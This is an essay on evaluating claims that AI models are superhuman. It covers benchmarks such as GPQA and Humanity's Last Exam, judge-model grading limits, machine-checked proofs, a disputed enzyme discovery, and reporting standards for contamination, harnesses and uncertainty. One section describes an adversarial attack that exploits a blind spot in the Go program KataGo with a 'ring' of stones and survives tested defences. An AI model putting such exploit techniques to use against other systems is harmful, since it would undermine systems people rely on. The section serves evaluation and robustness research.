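Rein and colleagues (2023) built GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with doctorates, or working towards them, wrote the questions, and two other experts in the same field tried to answer each one. So did three people with similar training in other fields, who could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. The experts scored 65% and the others 34%, while guessing would give 25%. Developers mostly report results on the "diamond" subset, 198 questions that experts tended to get right and outsiders wrong.

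The experts scored 81% on this subset, but that figure is inflated because a question was more likely to be included if the experts had answered it correctly. When OpenAI had new experts answer the same questions in 2024, they scored about 70%. Google reported 94% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, which leaves almost no room to distinguish newer models.

Humanity's Last Exam (Phan and colleagues, 2025) has 2,500 questions on more than a hundred subjects, written by nearly a thousand contributors. A question went to human reviewers only if leading models of the time had failed it. This selection kept the first scores low, with most models below 10%. By April 2026, Anthropic had reported scores of about 57% for Claude Mythos Preview without tools and 65% with them. Some of the remaining errors may be in the answer key. Reviewers did not have to check a solution fully if that would take more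 than five minutes. The research organisation FutureHouse found published evidence against the official answers to about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions it examined.

A high score on an exam this broad doesn't mean that a model beats specialists in their own fields. Suppose an exam covers 100 fields equally, and each specialist gets 90% right in one field and 5% in the others. Each specialist then scores 5.85% overall. A model that gets 50% right in every field scores more than eight times as high, but does worse than each specialist in that specialist's own field. A panel of all 100 specialists, each answering the questions in their own field, would score 90%.

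GPQA allows the more demanding comparison, since its experts answered questions from their own fields. The models' lead there is good evidence that they answer such questions better than a typical specialist. But the questions have four options and a known answer, and working scientists spend most of their time on problems with neither. (Both comparisons also depend on who the human experts were and whether the models had seen the questions in training.)

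### Searching for the worst case

Exam scores are averages, and a system with a superhuman average can still have weaknesses that almost any opponent could exploit. The best-known example is KataGo, an open-source Go program that is much stronger than any human player. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The second program won over 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs could beat the second program.

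In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker lures KataGo into building a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo rates the ring as safe until the ring can no longer be saved. People can also learn the trick. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program without a computer's help.

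Ordinary matches were very unlikely to reveal this weakness. If a dangerous position came up by chance in one game in a million, there would be a 99% chance that it never appeared in 10,000 games. An attacker, however, can steer towards that position in every game.

Tseng and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences: training KataGo on hand-made examples of the attack, training it repeatedly against new attackers, and replacing its network with a different type. Some of these stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers still won roughly 80 to 90% of games against each defended program, mostly with variants of the ring. KataGo is still superhuman on average because it plays typical positions better than people do, but the attack shows that a program this strong can play worse than people in some positions.

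### When the examiner doesn't know the answer

Examiners can judge a Go program by whether it wins and check exam responses against an answer key, but they need another way to grade a model that knows more than they do.

One idea is to let another model grade most of the answers and have human experts grade only a few, to correct for the judge's errors. Let s be 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let g be the judge's grade on the same scale. With N answers graded by the judge and n others graded by both the judge and experts, we can estimate the model's accuracy as

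$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\lambda g_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(s_i-\lambda g_i\right).$$

The second sum removes the judge's bias, and λ sets the weight of the judge's grades. With unlimited judge grades and the best λ, n expert grades give as precise an estimate as n/(1 − ρ²) expert grades would without a judge, where ρ is the correlation between s and g.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that ρ² is at most 1/2 if the judge's grades are right no more often than the model's answers. Such a judge can therefore at best halve the number of expert grades needed, and no other way of correcting the judge's bias does better. The result excludes judges that are so reliably wrong that one could reverse their grades.

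If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge can also grade with 90% accuracy by approving every answer, which provides no information. The best possible judge with this accuracy catches every wrong answer but also rejects an equal number of right ones. For this judge, ρ² is 0.44, so 556 expert grades combined with the judge's grades give as precise an estimate as 1,000 expert grades alone. In the experiments by Dorner and colleagues, the savings were smaller than the theoretical limit.

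The limit matters most for the newest models, because any available judge is likely to be weaker than the model it grades. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's rates of false approval and false rejection in its calculation of the model's accuracy. If those rates were known exactly, the share of answers the judge approved would be enough to calculate the accuracy, without further expert grades. But someone has to measure the rates on expert-graded answers or assume them.

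Examiners can also look for contradictions. Suppose a model gives an event a 60% chance of happening and, when asked separately, a 60% chance of not happening. The right probabilities add up to 100%, so at least one answer is off by 10 points or more. Examiners can tell this without knowing whether the event will happen. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, used many rules like this. They found that a superhuman chess program gave opposite evaluations to equivalent positions, and that GPT-4 predicted sports records would get worse in some years. A model that made bail decisions granted bail to one defendant only after the researchers added a felony to his record.

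Consistency checks can show that a model is wrong somewhere, but they can't show that it is right. For example, a forecaster that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question is consistent about an event and its opposite, because the two probabilities add up to 100%, but its forecasts contain no information about whether the event will happen.

Examiners can test forecasts by waiting for the outcomes, which also guarantees that the answers weren't in the training data. But this can take decades for long-range forecasts, and it can take many outcomes to show that one forecaster is better than another. Suppose a type of event happens 70% of the time, and a model puts the chance at 70% while a human expert puts it at 60%. Each outcome then provides on average 0.031 bits of evidence that the model's forecasts are better, so collecting 10 bits takes about 320 independent events.

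### Machine-checked proofs and the 722 manuscripts

Mathematicians can test a claim as soon as it comes with a proof, because a proof is usually easier to check than to find. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a small program called the kernel accepts a theorem only if every step of its proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The kernel can check a proof that no person could have found or even read.

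On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they belong to 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. Most were produced by a fixed procedure that used an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computation per result. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof.

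OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more. It says it found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae, relaying Scientific American, credits outside experts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs without Lean code to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

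Human review of the other proofs is slow, partly because many are hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague found the solution to one of his favorite problems unintelligible. One of the most prominent results, a special case of the Hodge conjecture, was still unchecked in late November. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays the Financial Times, the number theorist Dongryul Kim said the result had simplified his own work, but that he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof.

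Even a proof that Lean accepts may not prove what its title claims. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Lean confirms that an argument proves the statement at the top of the file, but people have to check that this statement is the famous problem. The Lean code may also differ from the written proof. Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found such a mismatch in OpenAI's solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which was released with Lean code in September. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a correct solution, and that OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two different proofs.

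A company's description of a theorem needs the same care. OpenAI announced in October that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, but a committee of physicists kept the 1,147-page manuscript private for about a month. After the manuscript was released, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a post on a Columbia University mathematics blog, objected to OpenAI calling one part a completion of the Standard Model, the current theory of particles, because the construction has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model requires.

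A later proof passed a much more thorough check. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had developed the proof with Claude, and it consists of 17 million lines of Lean code. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it a day later. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they ran several independent checking programs. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that two tools confirmed that his theorem matched the library's statement of the hypothesis.

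Nobody fully understands this proof yet, including Alpöge, who says he is not an expert in the parts that Claude worked out. The proof is therefore unusually clear evidence that a model can help reach a true result beyond what people knew. But Alpöge chose the general approach, so it is evidence about the two of them working together.

### Was the result new, and was it hard?

A correct proof of a theorem that people have already proved doesn't show superhuman knowledge, and checking a proof in Lean doesn't show whether the theorem is new. In 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had instead found existing solutions that the keeper of the problem list had missed. Scientific American reported that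 two of the most exciting results in a batch from GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 used ideas from recent papers without proper citation.

The First Proof test avoided this problem by using ten research questions that its organisers and other contributors had solved but whose solutions they had not yet published. They could therefore judge the answers, but the test is limited to questions that at least one person can answer. Judging was still difficult. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that OpenAI considered at least five of its model's ten attempts likely to be correct, and that it had lost confidence in another after comments from the organisers and other mathematicians.

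It is also unclear how hard people had tried to solve the problems in the 722 manuscripts, since a question can stay open for decades because nobody works on it. Some questions were so specialized that several mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI published 372 families of results from about 4,000 problems, or roughly one for every eleven, but this isn't a success rate because the company chose which results to publish. Sutherland wants it to publish the problems its model failed to solve too, which would let mathematicians see whether the model solves the problems that experts find hard or a different set.

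### The disputed enzyme

Biologists have to test what an enzyme does in a laboratory, because no proof can establish it. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced on September 23 that Claude had found the system with only high-level direction from the company's scientists. About 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching a database of DNA sequences. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, and picked 20 for closer study, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

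An agent noticed a series of short repeats and a gene for an unknown protein next to one of these genes in viruses that infect bacteria. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind modern gene editing. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, Anthropic claimed only the repeats and the additional protein as new because earlier studies had already identified the reverse transcriptase. Human scientists carried out the first experiments. The system's function is still unknown, and the results appeared as a preprint that other scientists had not reviewed.

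A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his group had studied these enzymes for four years and had found the same arrangement more than a year earlier. The group had not published its work, but for three years its members had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key findings with it in the process. Mestre worried that Anthropic had used this information to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). The dispute was still in the news on October 8, when Hunt (2026) reported on it in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

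If Mestre's account of his group's work is right, the discovery was not beyond human knowledge, regardless of what Claude was trained on. It could still be impressive, because if none of the group's findings were in the model's training data, the agents took 21 hours to reach a result that had taken specialists years and that no published paper contained. A Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system, so other people were also close to the discovery.

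If the training data included the findings, Claude may have recalled where to look. Even a faint memory could have helped a lot, because picking one gene out of 200,000 takes less than 18 bits of information. The prompts could also have narrowed the search, but Anthropic did not publish their exact wording. Further laboratory work may show what the enzyme does, but not where the idea came from. To settle that, someone outside the company would have to examine the training data and the agents' records.

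## What should a capability claim state and show?

Outsiders can't fully judge Anthropic's claim about the enzyme without the exact prompts. Most claims about what a model can do rest on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers often leave out details of benchmarks too. Researchers have drawn up standards for capability claims, mostly in response to mistakes by developers and journalists.

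### Define the ability and test that ability

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. Mathematical reasoning can't be observed directly either. A benchmark for it might use school word problems, but these also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, so a wrong answer doesn't show which ability the model lacks.

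*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks. The papers came from leading machine learning and language processing conferences up to 2024, and 29 specialists read them.

| What the paper provides | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| a definition of the ability | 78.2% |
| evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| a comparison with people | 32.4% |
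| a comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Almost half of the definitions concerned abilities whose meaning is disputed, such as harmlessness. The percentages are rough, because two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. But if reporting uncertainty were common, the review would probably still have shown it.

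A test can also cover too narrow a part of an ability. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, the high-school mathematics competition. Contestants can't use calculators, so the problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A high score therefore doesn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers, which are difficult for language models. Other tests require skills beyond the ability being tested. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a structured format such as JSON, which a model may get wrong even when its answer is correct.

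Even when a capability is carefully defined, a test may measure something else. Psychologists check for this by seeing whether tests of the same ability agree more closely with each other than with tests of other abilities. This is hard with language models because larger models score higher on almost every test. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the standard statistical method from psychology tends to extract from benchmark scores one dominant "ability" that mostly reflects model size. Two medical tests might therefore agree closely without measuring medical knowledge in particular, and a law test might agree with them just as closely.

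Kearns proposed a statistical model in which a trained model's size influences a few abilities, and these determine its scores, apart from measurement error. It fitted the results from a public leaderboard better than the psychologists' method. It also predicted scores on held-out tasks more accurately than a scaling-law method that ignores measurement error. The work is a master's thesis that tested the approach on one collection of results, so it doesn't yet give developers a way to certify a new benchmark.

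### Describe the people in the comparison

Whether a score is superhuman depends on which people took the test. On GPQA, a score of 50% beats highly trained people from other fields but not experts in the question's field. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Wei and colleagues on reports that describe a model as "above human average" without defining how expert the people were.

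STREAM is a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, and most of it would suit other subjects equally well. It asks developers to describe the people they tested, how they recruited them, how they scored, and how the human test differed from the model's. Developers should also explain how they got people to perform well, including time and pay. People paid a flat fee per question earn most by guessing quickly, but a bonus for right answers gives them a reason to think. STREAM asks developers with no human baseline to explain why and to offer another comparison.

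The number of people also matters. If individual scores typically differ from the average by 10 points, the average for five people is uncertain by about 9 points in either direction, and the average for 100 people by about 2.

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, recommend giving people the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI system. They propose testing a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. That sample suits their purpose of comparing AI systems with people across ten broad mental abilities, but it would set a very low bar for a claim about medicine or law.

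Testers also have to make sure the human participants aren't using a model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists unauthorized use of AI by the control group among the threats to a trial. The same could happen in an online test of human experts, and the developer would then be comparing its model partly with other models.

### State the harness and the scoring rule

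ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. In September 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the test, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. A harness is the software around a model in a test, which sets its tools, memory and number of attempts.

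In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it saved. The Provider Adapter harness preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, so the model could reuse earlier work. The Provider Adapter run scored higher and cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the Standard run. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none. That is 34 points higher than its score at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

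OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", in a sentence that doesn't mention a harness. Many news reports, including TNW's by its own account, compared this figure with the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two scores came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, which produced the 7.8%, Astra led by 55 points instead of 92. That is still a very large improvement, but the difference in harness accounts for 37 points of the reported gap.

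Either harness is defensible. People who play these games remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so a harness that discards a model's reasoning may understate what the model can do. But a comparison between models from different companies is fair only if they work under the same conditions. Burnell and colleagues favor testing the whole system, with all its built-in tools, because that is what people use. They concede that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, and that some tools defeat the purpose of a test. If a system can search the web, for example, questions about historical events no longer test its memory.

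The scoring rule can change a result just as much. A model that gets half of its attempts right will succeed at least once in eight independent attempts 99.6% of the time, so a report should say whether a score of 99.6% comes from one attempt or eight. Guessing also inflates scores on multiple-choice tests. If a model guesses evenly among four options whenever it doesn't know the answer, a score of 90% means it knows about 87% of the answers. Developers sometimes change the format of a published test. McCaslin and colleagues mention that OpenAI turned a multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols into an open-ended one for its o3 model to make it harder and more realistic. Readers who don't know about such a change can't interpret the score.

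### Check the questions and whether they leaked

SWE-bench Verified was long the best-known test of programming ability. A model has to fix a problem in a real software project, and automatic tests check whether the fix works. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the 27.6% of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

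That is at least 16% of the whole benchmark. A program that solved every problem correctly might therefore score only about 84%, so the last few points below that level are weak evidence of programming ability. The audit covered only problems that models often failed, so it would have missed most tests that are too easy to pass.

The Decoder reported that the audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Such leakage is called contamination. If a share c of the questions has leaked and the model gets all of those right, its score s and its accuracy p on the remaining questions are related by

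$$s = c + (1-c)\,p.$$

If a model answers every leaked question correctly, a score of 90% corresponds to an accuracy of 87.5% on unseen questions when a fifth of the test has leaked, and 80% when half of it has. Limited capacity does not prevent a model from memorizing the leaked answers, because the answers to 200 four-option questions come to 400 bits, which a network could store in about 200 parameters at 2 bits each.

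Replacing a contaminated test helps only for a while. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro, the successor OpenAI had recommended, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes how the company then had to audit that benchmark too. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some questions secret and putting a unique string of characters in the published files, so that developers can find the test and remove it from their training data. When other researchers wrote new questions like the GSM8K word problems, models did significantly worse on them, probably because the original questions had leaked.

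Faulty questions are hard to find if developers publish only a total score. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that they should publish each question, the model's response and its score. Anyone could then compare many models and look for questions that strong models miss more often than weak ones, a pattern that often indicates an error in the answer key. To show that this is practical, the paper presents OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 questions.

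### Give the uncertainty

Suppose a model answers 180 of 200 questions correctly. If the questions are a random sample of those the test could have asked, the 95% interval for the model's accuracy is roughly

$$0.9 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times 0.1}{200}} \;=\; 0.9 \pm 0.042,$$

or about 86% to 94%. Halving the width takes four times as many questions. To know the accuracy to within one point, a tester would need almost 3,500. The formula fails for perfect scores, where it gives an interval of zero width. A model that gets all 200 questions right could still have an accuracy as low as 98.5%.

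Now suppose a doctor answers 172 of the same 200 questions correctly, or 86%. If we treat the two scores as unrelated, the model's lead is 4 points, with an uncertainty of 6.4 points either way. If we instead compare the answers question by question, and find that only the model was right on 20 questions and only the doctor on 12, the uncertainty falls to 5.5 points, because the questions that both got right no longer add noise. Even so, the model's lead could easily be due to chance. The more precise calculation requires the individual answers, which is another reason to publish them.

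These intervals account only for chance in which questions the test included. Burnell and colleagues point out that results also vary because models give different answers when asked again, and because a test may be badly written or measure something other than the intended ability. Repeating the test shows how much the answers vary, but not whether the test measures the intended ability.

### Disclose how many runs there were

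A developer may test eight versions of a model and report the best one. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, give a limit on how much information about the right answers this choice can pass on. If V is the answer key, C the set of N candidates and K the number of the chosen one, then

$$I(V;C_K\mid C)\;\le\;H(K\mid C)\;\le\;\log_2 N.$$

Choosing one of N versions conveys at most log₂ N bits. For eight versions, that is 3 bits, less than 1% of a 400-bit answer key.

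Mao and colleagues stress that the limit applies to information, not to scores. A single bit is enough to choose between a perfect candidate and a terrible one. Even when all the candidates are equally good, picking the best score inflates the result. Suppose each of eight versions has a true accuracy of 85% and their errors are independent. On 200 questions, their scores will typically vary by about 2.5 points, and the highest of the eight will be 3.6 points too high on average. With a hundred versions, it will be about 6 points too high.

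The limit also assumes that the developer learns nothing from the scores except which version scored highest. A score on 200 questions can take 201 different values, so it can reveal up to 7.7 bits. A developer who submits a hundred versions and adjusts each according to the previous scores could in principle get more bits from the scores than the answer key contains. Real scores reveal less because they cluster together.

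Kearns cites a case from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two answers. Singh and colleagues found in 2025 that companies had distorted its rankings by reporting only some of their results. Developers can avoid this problem by choosing a version on one set of questions and reporting its score on another. If they have only one set, they should at least report the average score and the number of versions they tried.

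### Why one failure doesn't show inability

A claim that a model can't do something needs as much support as a claim that it can. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model got past the first level in the official harness. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels in a harness that retained the model's reasoning. A model can also score low because safety training made it refuse, the testers used a poor prompt, or it failed to recall facts it had stored.

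Two models with the same low score can differ greatly in how much they would improve with further training. Mao and colleagues tested saved copies of OLMo, an open language model, from different points in its training on synthetic arithmetic problems. Two copies each scored 3.5%. After the same reinforcement learning, the best run of one reached 8.5% and the best run of the other reached 55%.

Mao and colleagues tested whether the additional training had taught the second copy arithmetic by replacing the rewards with coin flips, which carry no information about which answers are right. Accuracy for one copy from a later stage of training still rose from 13.5% by an average of 26.8 points, and four of eight runs ended between 59% and 77.5%. The rewards can't have taught that copy the answers, so it must have been able to do much of the arithmetic already. The effect was erratic, and coin-flip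 training lowered accuracy for some other copies from the same stage. Mao and colleagues also think the training may only have improved how the model chooses its words. Even if so, a tester who saw only the original 13.5% would have underestimated the model.

A claim of inability should therefore state which prompts, tools and training the testers tried, how many attempts they made, and which safeguards were active. If a model fails 100 independent attempts, its success rate could still be as high as 3%. That may be reassuring if each user gets only one attempt, but a user who makes a thousand attempts could expect up to 30 successes.

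### Do such standards cost too much?

Developers often report under commercial deadlines, and thorough tests take time and money. The human baseline is usually the most expensive part. Testing 300 doctors for four hours each, at an assumed $150 an hour, would cost $180,000, about seven times as much as ARC Prize's run of Astra in the Standard harness. Academic groups can rarely afford this, and a company might have released its next model before the results were ready.

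Most of the other requirements take little effort, because developers only have to write down what they did. McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page template for this. Every benchmark run already produces the individual answers, which developers usually throw away after calculating the total. Bean and colleagues note that a small, well-chosen set of questions can be cheaper and more informative than a large one. They don't expect every benchmark to meet every item on their checklist, only that its authors explain the items they skip.

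The doctors' results would also remain useful for comparisons with later models, as long as the questions stay secret and the medical knowledge they test doesn't change. A developer who can't afford a human baseline can still publish the model's score without comparing it to people. Only developers who want to claim that their model beats experts need to pay for a baseline, and such claims can influence investors, regulators and patients.

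A harder objection is that the requirements conflict. Publishing every question helps outsiders find errors, but it puts the test on the web, where the next model may learn it. Developers could publish the questions they no longer use and let an independent auditor examine the rest. For details that would be dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement in which the report includes a statement from the outside examiner.

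### "Our model knows more medicine than any doctor"

Imagine that a company makes this claim because its model scored 90% on 200 multiple-choice questions from old licensing exams, while "humans" averaged 76%.

We can check part of the claim without testing the model, by asking whether the necessary information could have reached it. Published medicine could have. If it consisted of a million facts of 50 bits each, a network could store them in 25 million parameters at 2 bits per parameter. But a doctor who felt a patient's abdomen this morning and hasn't written anything down knows something that is in neither the training data nor the prompt. By the data processing inequality, the model can't have that information and can at best make a good guess from other evidence. The same applies to a drug warning issued after training ended, unless the model can look it up. Taken literally, the claim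 is false, because almost every doctor knows some medical facts that the model has no access to. The company could at most claim that its model knows more published medicine, and even there the model may have learned little about a disease that only a few case reports describe.

The company then has to say what it means by "knowing medicine". Exam questions describe a patient in a few lines and list possible diagnoses, whereas a doctor has to decide what to ask and which findings matter. The score therefore supports a claim about answering written questions. The company could strengthen it by showing that the model also does well on real case notes where later tests confirmed the diagnosis.

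The 76% can't be interpreted until the company describes the people whose answers produced it. They might be students who spent a minute on each question for a small fee. "Any doctor" includes the best specialist in every field, so cardiologists should answer the cardiology questions and neurologists the neurology questions, with enough time and a reason to try hard. The old exam is too short for this comparison. It has only ten questions in each of 20 fields, so a one-question difference between the model and a cardiologist could easily be due to chance. An exam with 200 questions per field would have 4,000 in total.

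Even this wouldn't justify the word "any". Burnell and colleagues note that the uncertainty of the best score in a sample is difficult to estimate. Suppose the model beats all 300 doctors in a random sample, and ignore the luck in their scores. At 95% confidence, up to 1% of all doctors could still be better than the model, which would be 10,000 people in a country with a million doctors.

The company should also state the test conditions. If the model could search the web, the doctors need the same access, and the company should claim that its system finds medical information well. If the claim is about what the model knows, both the model and the doctors have to work without references. The company should name the exact model version, publish the prompt and state whether each side got one attempt. It should say how it scored "I don't know", since a careful doctor may decline to guess where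 a model picks an option.

Old licensing questions have probably been on the web for years. If 40% of them were in the model's training data and the model remembered all their answers, its accuracy on the others was only 83%. Specialists should write new questions after the training data have been collected, and other specialists should check the answer key against current guidelines.

Even without leakage, the original score would be uncertain by 4 points either way. If the company had also tried eight prompts and reported the best, a few of its points might be due to luck. The company can use the old questions to choose a prompt, then run the model once on the 4,000 new ones. A score of 90% there would be accurate to within about a point. Wrong answers wouldn't prove that the model lacks the facts, since it might answer correctly with another prompt.

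If the model still did better than the specialists on average, the company could say that this version, without references, answers written questions about published medicine more accurately than a typical specialist in the relevant field. That wouldn't show that doctors who use the model make better decisions. To find that out, the company would have to give a randomly chosen group of doctors access to the model and compare their decisions with those of doctors without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that the results of even such a trial would apply only to the model version, tasks and kind of doctors tested.
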